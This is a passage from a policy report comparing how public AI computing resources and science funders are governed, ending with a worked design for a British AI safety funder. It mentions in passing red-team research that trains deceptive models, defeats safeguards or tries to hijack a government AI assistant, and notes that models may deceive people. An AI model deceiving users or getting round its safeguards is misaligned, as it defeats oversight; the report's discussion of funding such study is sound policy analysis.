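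The EU and the countries that pay for a supercomputer each get a share of its time. Each country allocates its own share. For the EU's share, an Access Resource Committee of independent experts helps to design the competitions, rank the proposals and allocate the hours. The committee's bureau covers ten fields, including AI and industry, but has no seats for AI safety. Both of its seats for economics, the social sciences and the humanities are vacant, so it has nobody from those fields to argue for, say, a study of how chatbots change people's opinions.

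This arrangement may soon change. In January 2026 the EU amended the EuroHPC regulation so that it could invest in "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that consortia will build. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the EU will own a share of the computing time and pass it on to European start-ups. The Council of the EU (2025) also adjusted countries' voting rights for this work. According to a European Parliament summary, legal entities from outside the participating countries cannot normally join a consortium, though the Commission can allow it in justified cases. That would keep most American AI companies from co-owning the machines. Academics could still have to compete with start-ups for computing time, as they do in Britain.

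### America's matching service

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads, connects researchers with computing time, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies provide. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026).

NSF has instead made the pilot more permanent. In September 2026 it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, which pays for coordination, training and a website but would not buy a large supercomputer. By the time of the award, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources.

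The operator must follow goals and requirements set by NSF and other federal partners. NSF answers to a president who can dismiss its director and has already removed all of its board members. San Diego's deputy director has said the operations centre is aligned with Trump's Genesis Mission. Under the 2025 executive order on grants, NSF could probably end the San Diego award if the award no longer served the agency's priorities.

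An act of Congress would offer more protection. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, MeriTalk reported, but NAIRR still had no permanent legal status in September.

### California's unfunded plan

California's design is the most carefully balanced of the four, but its computing cluster has not been built. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), better known for its rules on frontier AI companies, also provides for this public cluster, called CalCompute. A consortium of 14 unpaid members would plan it. The secretary of the state's Government Operations Agency would choose four academics and four technical experts. The speaker of the Assembly would choose three trade unionists, and a Senate committee would choose three people from public interest groups.

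The secretary would therefore appoint eight of the 14 members, a majority, but two other offices would also appoint members. The consortium would recommend how to govern the cluster, who could use it and how to choose projects. It would then dissolve, so its members would not automatically go on to manage the cluster.

The provisions for CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, don't take effect until the legislature provides money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, reported that the legislature had not done so and that the consortium therefore had no members. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* for May (2026) lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, none of them CalCompute. In the enacted California State Budget, the chapter *General Government and Statewide Issues* includes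 $1 million for Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, but does not mention CalCompute.

The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an online tracker, shows no report. Volunteers have been asking for donations on the funding site Manifund to write one themselves.

Californian universities and colleges have found a cheaper way to share machines. They buy their own chips and let a central team run them as one network. It had 1,044 GPUs in March (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026), about a fifth as many as Isambard-AI. A governor could not close the network through the state budget because the universities and colleges own the hardware.

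### How much reaches safety research

| | UK AIRR | US NAIRR | EuroHPC | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Government pays, two universities run them | Belong to agencies, universities and companies | EuroHPC owns or co-owns them | None yet |
| Who governs | UKRI and the business ministry; no board named in the rules | NSF, through an operator in San Diego | Commission and 39 countries | Planned consortium of 14, not appointed |
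| How time is divided | Open competitions on ministers' themes, plus a company route | Matching researchers with what providers offer | Separate EU and national shares | Consortium would advise |
| Who can override | Ministry and UKRI can pause projects | NSF and the White House; donors can leave | Board majority; each country for its own share | Legislature, by withholding money |
| Capacity | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel GPUs | About 5,000 H100 GPUs (campaigners' estimate) | Largest machine has about 24,000 GPUs | None |
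| Share for safety research | Not published | Not published | Not published | None |

The capacity figures are rough. The American figure comes from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which has a reason to make federal provision look small. Chip counts also don't show how much computing time goes to other sciences. For example, EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, serves climate scientists and physicists as well as AI researchers.

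The last row matters most for AI safety, and it is nearly empty. NAIRR's goals include advancing AI "interpretability, security and trust", but the published totals of teams and projects do not show how many work on them. In 2023 the British government promised priority access to the new machines to the taskforce that became AISI, but did not set a number of hours. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described CalCompute as a cluster for "AI research and safety testing", but the law does not reserve any time for testing.

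A steward could fix the reporting problem with little effort by labelling each award with its subject and publishing the hours. It could also reserve a minimum share for safety research. On Isambard-AI, 5% would be about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, enough for 47 projects of the smallest size in the open call but fewer than two of the largest. If there were too few good safety proposals to fill the quota, the steward could release the unclaimed hours to everybody else each month. A research council could not do this so easily with money.

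Small projects need much less than this. Britain's Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours within three months, according to a notice reposted by Startup Networks. That equals fewer than five chips running continuously. It is enough for a useful study of a small open-weight model, but not enough to test whether a safeguard that works on a small model still works on a large one.

### Donated time from the companies under study

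NAIRR had 27 business and non-profit partners during its pilot, by NSF's count, and it depends on them because its own budget is so small. They include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products are among those AI safety researchers most need to examine. Britain's Alignment Project has a milder version of this problem, because Amazon offered computing credits for it.

Donated computing credits leave the donor with more control than donated chips do. Once a university has installed a rack of Nvidia chips, Nvidia cannot easily take them back or see what runs on them. A credit is a promise of future time on the donor's own computers. The donor can let it lapse, and its terms of service may forbid things that safety researchers do on purpose, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers who hope for more credits also have a reason to soften what they publish.

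Credits may be the only way for academic safety researchers to study a closed model at scale, because a public supercomputer cannot run a model whose developer has not shared the weights. Refusing all company help would also have left hundreds of NAIRR's teams with fewer resources or none.

A better arrangement would put a steward between donors and researchers, as HEI stands between carmakers and scientists. Companies would promise computing time for several years, the steward would choose the users, and the donors would waive any terms that forbid safety testing. NAIRR already has such an intermediary, but its suppliers are more involved in the work than HEI would allow. One of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, joined on the understanding that its staff would help match researchers with resources. Those staff may well know best which machine suits each job, but they also have an interest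 in where the work goes.

NSF's announcement of the operations centre mentions more than 25 private partners but does not state how much of the computing time they supply. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell what would happen if the largest donor left. California's law lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute without restricting who gives them. But it requires the state to have a "fully owned and hosted" platform, so donors could add to the cluster but not replace it.

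### Sharing out time and policing its use

Operators of public supercomputers will eventually come under pressure to stop dangerous uses of them, such as training a model that designs toxins or stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model. An operator knows who its users are and can stop a job within minutes, which an outside regulator cannot do.

A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have had the Government Operations Agency both plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and issue regulations on which AI models the law covered, according to the California Legislature's text. A 2025 law separated the two jobs. Companies now report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the rules.

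The danger from public machines is limited. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An Isambard-AI chip can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision normally used for training. The largest award in the open call, 1.4 million GPU hours, would therefore allow about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. The whole machine would need seven months at top speed to reach the threshold, and real training runs are much slower. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing, but a criminal could rent a few chips commercially for that without having five reviewers assess the plan.

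Policing would burden safety researchers more than most users. They train models to deceive, write prompts that defeat safeguards, and test what models know about pathogens, so their jobs would look among the most suspicious. The steward would need the same scarce experts as the testing institutes to tell a careful experiment from a reckless one. Users might also start describing their work vaguely, which would make a dangerous project harder to spot. Policing would also give the steward an excuse to get rid of an embarrassing study, much as the security power could give the Australian minister one.

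A steward can still do some checking without becoming a regulator. British applicants already have to answer questions about research security and get a score for how they handle ethical issues. The steward could verify users' identities, keep records and stop a job in an emergency, then pass the case to specialists at a body such as AISI. It should also have to give the user reasons and a decision within a fixed period, perhaps ten working days. The deadline matters more than it would for a grant, because the steward can replace computing hours lost to an investigation only by taking them from another user.

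## Which governance features protected independence and accountability

The tables below compare ten bodies on eight features. The first table covers how ministers can control a body, and the second covers how the body makes decisions and answers for them. "Ministers" here includes American presidents and cabinet secretaries. A dash marks a feature that played little part in a body's disputes.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Length of budget | Power to direct it |
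|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | Ministers | — | Four years, divided by ministers' priorities | Wide, but ministers must consider the Haldane principle |
| Australian Research Council | Minister appoints board; board picks chief executive | Minister, for listed causes only (board) | — | Not over individual grants, except on security grounds |
| NSF | President; Senate must approve the director | President, at will | One year, voted by Congress | Wide, through executive orders |
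| Atomic Energy Commission | President | — | — | Managers who promoted reactors controlled safety research |
| Health Effects Institute | Industry and EPA must both approve directors | No minister | Five-year EPA grants, plus industry money | None |
| Alan Turing Institute | Founding universities had their own people on the board | No minister | Five years, reopened in the second | None, but a letter was enough |
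| ARIA | Minister appoints chair; chair appoints executives | Minister: chair at will, executives on security grounds only | No legal minimum | National security only |
| AISI | Its ministry | Its ministry, under civil service rules | Part of the ministry's budget | Ministers set its remit |
| US testing centre | Commerce secretary | Administration, at will | One year | Wide and often informal |
| UK AI Research Resource | No board in its rules | — | Five-year expansion plan | Officials can pause any project |

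| Body | Who decides grants | Publication | Conflicts of interest | Audit and scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | Experts, within ministers' themes | — | Reviewers stand aside | National Audit Office, MPs |
| Australian Research Council | Board; minister for three programmes | Minister can keep reasons for security refusals secret | Council raised one against a grantee | Parliament; independent review due in 2026–27 |
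| NSF | Staff after peer review; political appointees can overrule | — | — | Congress, courts |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Managers who promoted reactors | Shelved an accident estimate | One agency promoted and policed the industry | Congress, public hearings |
| Health Effects Institute | Independent committee, then board | Every study | Separate committees; balanced funders | Review Committee, published accounts |
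| Alan Turing Institute | — | — | Founders could veto reform | Reviews for its main funder |
| ARIA | One programme director | Exempt from freedom of information law | Recusal | National Audit Office, MPs |
| AISI | AISI, with outside reviewers | No legal right, no known suppression | Raises research money from companies it tests | MPs, freedom of information law |
| US testing centre | — | Officials stopped its reports | Company ties counted against a director | Congress |
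| UK AI Research Resource | Officials, after applicants review each other | No figures on hours by subject | Government owns shares in some users | — |

### Protection from ministers

The power to dismiss did the most damage, and the fastest. The White House dismissed the entire National Science Board in a day and removed the head of the US testing centre after four days. CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* reports that the Board was due to meet the following week and was finishing a report on American science.

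Written protection from dismissal has a shorter record. ARIA's executives and the Australian council's board both have it, but no minister seems to have tried to remove any of them. In 2025 the US president dismissed a nuclear regulator without citing any of the grounds in the law. When he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, he did cite a cause, alleged mortgage fraud. The administration accepted that Congress could limit the dismissal of governors but argued that only the president could judge whether there was a cause (Chemerinsky, 2026, *A President Unbound*). Chief Justice Roberts replied that this would in effect turn the protection into "at-will employment" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Court held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. A list of causes therefore gives little protection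 unless the law also says who decides whether a cause exists.

Joint approval of appointments has the best record, but the parties check each other only if they want different things. Neither carmakers nor the EPA can fill the Health Effects Institute's board alone, and the institute has lasted 46 years. The Alan Turing Institute's founders also shared power, but they were all universities with similar interests.

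A multi-year budget protected a body only while its funder kept to it. A minister reopened the Turing's five-year settlement in its second year, while NSF, which is funded one year at a time, avoided a 57% cut because Congress refused to pass it. The appropriations committees, which decide spending, have also largely rejected deep cuts at other science agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill*. These cases suggest that a yearly vote by a friendly legislature protects funding better than a multi-year promise from a ministry, though a hostile legislature could reverse this.

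Setting a funding target in law is much weaker than providing the money. Widder counts four times in twenty years that Congress authorised a doubling of NSF's budget that never happened. A 2022 law authorised about $81 billion for the agency over five years, but Congress provided almost none of the promised increase. The same law gave the semiconductor industry its money directly. Being created by statute may still help part of an agency survive. The president's 2027 request would cut NSF's technology directorate, which Congress created by statute, by 43%, but would close the social science directorate, which has no statute of its own.

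Rules about who decides grants mostly kept ministers out of award decisions. No minister is known to have picked or refused an individual UKRI grant, and since July 2024 Australia's minister has refused the Australian Research Council's ordinary grants only on security grounds. But governments still influenced funding by setting narrow themes, cancelling grants after they were awarded and defining security broadly. Rules on grants should therefore cover a project from the call for proposals to the final payment.

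Ministers sent letters to UKRI, the Australian council and the Turing instead of issuing formal directions, and all three bodies acted within weeks. Limits on formal directions therefore did not apply, and even a limit as strict as ARIA's would not have prevented this.

### Protection from grantees and companies

Recusal worked when a conflict was narrow, such as a contract with one supplier. It failed in Sweden, where reviewers with conflicts stood aside but their colleagues still favoured the applicants concerned. It was also inadequate for an ARIA chair whose new employer had an interest in much of the agency's work. According to McDonald, officials had judged his case under the general code of conduct for board members of public bodies. Few of the bodies covered by that code have a chair who might join a company with a stake in most of their decisions.

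Having no rule on former employers can also hurt a candidate. A published one would have settled, before the US centre appointed Collin Burns, whether his ties to Anthropic disqualified him.

Bodies required to publish their findings did better than those merely allowed to. The Health Effects Institute reports even the studies that hurt its sponsors, while the Atomic Energy Commission could shelve its accident estimate. AISI has published a great deal without such a duty, but under ministers who mostly agreed with it. A duty to publish is unusual in guarding against both ministers and companies, who may want to bury the same result.

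Outside reviewers did not criticise the founders' veto at the Alan Turing Institute until nine years after it opened. Members of parliament were much faster. ARIA's chair decided to resign two days after Chi Onwurah's committee wrote to the minister, so public questioning probably achieved more in those two days than the recusal terms had in a month.

### Where the two kinds of protection conflict

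Rules that make board members hard to remove protect a captured board as well as an honest one. If a statute had given the Alan Turing Institute's founding universities protected board seats, a minister with good reasons for reform would have had to wait for the members' terms to end or ask parliament to change the law.

Company funding makes a public body less dependent on ministers but more dependent on companies. Capping that funding has the opposite effect, because the body must ask ministers to replace any company money it turns down.

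Keeping company staff off a board also leaves more seats for academics, who apply for the grants. Truman raised this conflict of interest as one of his objections to the first NSF bill. A few seats for people from aviation safety, medicine or auditing would help with both problems, though they would need time to learn the subject.

A legal right of access to models would free a tester from relying on companies' goodwill. But ministers, or a regulator they appoint, would probably enforce that right, so the tester's independence from companies would depend partly on ministers' willingness to use their powers.

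### A worked design

The design below is for a hypothetical British body that funds AI safety research and allocates computing time for it. The numbers are illustrative, but doubling the budget would have little effect on the conclusions about timing and shares.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Board | Nine members on single six-year terms, three ending every two years |
| Dismissal | Listed causes only, with written reasons, 28 days to respond and an appeal to a court |
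| Budget | £60 million a year for five years, with £45 million from government and £15 million from companies |
| Company share | At most 10% of the budget from one company and 25% from all of them |
| Grants | Board decides; minister can refuse only on security grounds, with reasons to parliament's intelligence committee |
| Register | Body publishes every ministerial direction, letter or request about a particular grant, person or finding within ten working days |
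| Jobs at AI companies | Chair and chief executive wait 12 months before and after |
| Publication | A report on every study |
| Computing time | 10 million GPU hours a year: 50% safety research competition, 25% model testing, 15% small projects, 10% emergencies |

Three seats come up every two years, so a new government needs two rounds of appointments to fill the five seats required for a majority. That means two years if the government takes office just before a round, and nearly four if it has just missed one. If ministers could dismiss members at will, it would take one day, as it did for the White House with the National Science Board.

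Resignations could shorten the wait, because if ministers persuaded two members to leave early, the next round would give them five seats. The remaining members should therefore fill any early vacancy themselves for the rest of the term. Single terms also remove a chair's incentive to please ministers to win reappointment.

Britain's Alignment Project received £5.6 million of its £27 million, or 21%, from OpenAI. With the other £21.4 million unchanged, the 10% company cap would have limited OpenAI to about £2.4 million, and the project might have lost much of the remaining £3.2 million.

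Paying a departing chief executive £200,000 to stay at home for a one-year waiting period would cost a third of 1% of the budget. But few people would give up a company salary for a year to take a part-time board seat like ARIA's, which pays £15,000. The waiting period would therefore apply only to the two most powerful posts. Other members and staff would have to sell their shares in AI companies and, for a year, stand aside from decisions about a former employer. At most two of the nine members could work in the industry while serving.

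### Five shocks

Suppose the body awards £400,000 to a team that will try to hijack the AI assistant civil servants use, and the minister dislikes the grant. The minister could not strike it off a list or order the board to drop it. A letter demanding an investigation would go on the register, along with the board's reply, and the board would have to follow its ordinary complaints procedure before suspending the grant. The register deters only pressure that ministers want to hide, whereas Donelan posted her letter to UKRI on X because she wanted people to see it. The register would also miss a phone call that neither side recorded.

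The minister could still call the project a security risk. The intelligence committee would then see the reasons, which would discourage a flimsy excuse but might not stop a plausible one. The minister could also set a theme for the next five-year settlement that excludes this kind of work.

Suppose a new government halves its contribution from £45 million to £22.5 million. If the companies kept paying £15 million, they would provide 40% of the budget. The 25% cap, which is meant to limit company influence, would force them to reduce their contribution to £7.5 million. The total budget would then fall from £60 million to £30 million, a loss £7.5 million larger than the government's cut alone.

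The body could soften this by measuring the caps against its average budget over the previous three years. In the first year the companies could then still pay £15 million, and the total would be £37.5 million. Their share that year would be far above the intended limit, just when the body has least money to fall back on, but that seems better than breaking promises to researchers. If the body had planned to spend £36 million a year on three-year grants, a third of them starting each year, it would already owe £24 million to older projects. That would leave £6 million for staff, reviewers and all new grants if its income were £30 million, or £13.5 million if its income were £37.5 million.

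The design cannot prevent a funding cut or ensure that enough staff remain to spend the money that is left. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* (2026) reports that US government auditors found the administration had reduced the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds education research, from 192 employees to 22. The cuts disrupted contracts, data reporting and grants.

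ARIA's chair stayed in post, or would have stayed under the transition plan, for 98 days after officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. Under this design, a chair who accepted such a job would leave the board that day and wait a year before starting it, and a deputy would take over. The whole board would appoint the chief executive, so a vacancy in the chair would not block appointments, whereas at ARIA it can.

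The chair would still leave with knowledge of the body's plans, though much of it would be out of date after a year. A determined company might pay the chair to wait. The rule also could not stop a chair from favoring a future employer years before any job offer. A lifetime ban on company jobs might prevent this, but then almost nobody would be willing to serve.

If a company giving the maximum £6 million left, the budget would fall by 10%, to £54 million. The body could absorb this, especially if contributors had to give a year's notice. A joint withdrawal by all the companies would be much harder to absorb, because it would cost the body £15 million. This is conceivable, since the largest developers already have a common industry association.

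Companies' funding would probably matter less than access to their models. A funding cap or notice period would not have changed Anthropic's decision in September to withhold its latest model from AISI. Contributors could agree by contract to give funded researchers access to their models, but a company willing to lose its influence over a funder might also be willing to break the contract and pay damages, so guaranteed access would need a law.

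The body's 10 million GPU hours would keep about 1,140 chips running all year. Suppose a newly released model seems to help people make a pathogen, and a minister asks for every chip for three months. The emergency reserve would provide 114 chips at once. Before such an emergency, those chips would run jobs whose owners had agreed to interruptions.

If that was not enough, the minister could issue a direction, published on the register, to take up to half the chips for 30 days. The maximum would be about 411,000 GPU hours, or 4% of the year's supply. The body would compensate the displaced projects from the next competition. Any extension would need a new direction and a statement to parliament. Researchers would lose some weeks but would know when they could resume.

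A government that wanted the other half could probably get it, because it pays for the machines and the university running them would be unlikely to refuse in an emergency. The fixed shares are useful mainly against requests that are convenient rather than urgent, because a minister would have to justify the request in writing.

### What lies outside the design's reach

If board members learned that the minister disliked research on a popular product, they might quietly fund something else without being asked, and the register would be empty. Such anticipation is one possible explanation for the "Big Society" wording in the Arts and Humanities Research Council's plans. Requiring the board to publish reviewers' scores and its own reasons would make these choices easier to spot, but not where reviewers shared the board's caution.

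The design also depends on a legal system that allows protection from dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American version would probably lose that protection unless a court accepted that the body fell within the exception Roberts left. The exception covers an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted by the news site Common Dreams.

Staff below the leadership may keep some protection from dismissal. Chemerinsky notes that the Court left open whether civil service protections are constitutional, and suggests that the Court might distinguish between officers and ordinary employees. Designers of an American body could therefore leave as many grant decisions as possible to career staff. A private corporation like the Health Effects Institute would be safer from dismissals, though the government could still stop funding it.

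### The case against independence

The strongest argument for keeping AI safety work inside government is speed. Britain's taskforce became a testing institute in seven months, while ARIA needed 23 months to get from a funding promise to Royal Assent. According to the AI Security Institute, open-weight models now trail closed ones in cyberattack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as skilled at cyberattacks as today's best closed model at least 16 months before a body started today at ARIA's pace had its legal powers. During that time, a ministry could hire testers, find weaknesses and warn hospitals and banks.

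Independence would also slow the body once it existed. A minister can move 30 staff to a new danger in a week, but a board has to meet, publish criteria, invite proposals and deal with conflicts of interest. Each safeguard in the worked design adds days or months.

A tester outside government would probably also get less secret intelligence, and get it later. The US National Security Agency has taken a key role in the voluntary testing of new models. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) says that security agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier" models. A company with a dangerous flaw in its newest model might tell such an agency at once,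 but it would be more reluctant to tell a board that had to publish its findings.

Independence can also leave a body without political support, and in a budget dispute a responsible minister may protect a programme better than any statute. AISI's November warning shaped the prime minister's policy within a day, whereas ministers responded to complaints at the Turing by saying it was independent, and to cuts to astronomy by saying that programme budgets were UKRI's responsibility. Widder argues that NSF's standing in the executive branch collapsed over twenty years while its mandates grew, and the Genesis Mission went to the Department of Energy, which has a cabinet secretary to argue for it.

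Another objection is that how much danger from AI a country should accept is a political question, and nine experts with protected seats have no mandate to answer it. Voters who think the board spends too little on job losses, or too much on remote catastrophes, would have to wait up to four years for a new majority.

A public body can have some of the supposed benefits of independence without being independent. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI safety institute. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for making it a GmbH, a limited company, citing pay and flexibility. Under German company law, the owner of a GmbH can give its managers binding instructions, so the state could pay competitive salaries and keep full control.

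These arguments are much stronger for testing models than for awarding grants. A tester needs access to secret information, quick decisions and a minister who will act on a warning. A university team studying why models deceive people needs none of these, but it does need to know its funding will last three years. The democratic objection also applies more to research themes, which ministers would still set, than to individual projects. So a government could keep its testers close to ministers, with a legal right to publish, and have a board like the one above award the grants and computing time.

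The speed argument is partly about when to legislate, since a unit can start inside a ministry and get its statute later, although AISI is still waiting for its own. The secrecy argument also has a weakness, because a tester with access to secrets may be unable to tell the public what it finds, as is the case with the American centre.

An AI safety funder would struggle to match NSF's political backing. NSF survived its worst budget proposals because members of Congress wanted it to, and many of them have universities in their districts that depend on its grants. A safety funder with £60 million a year would support perhaps a hundred teams in a few cities. It would have far fewer defenders in parliament than NSF has in Congress, and some of the companies it studied would have more defenders there than it did.
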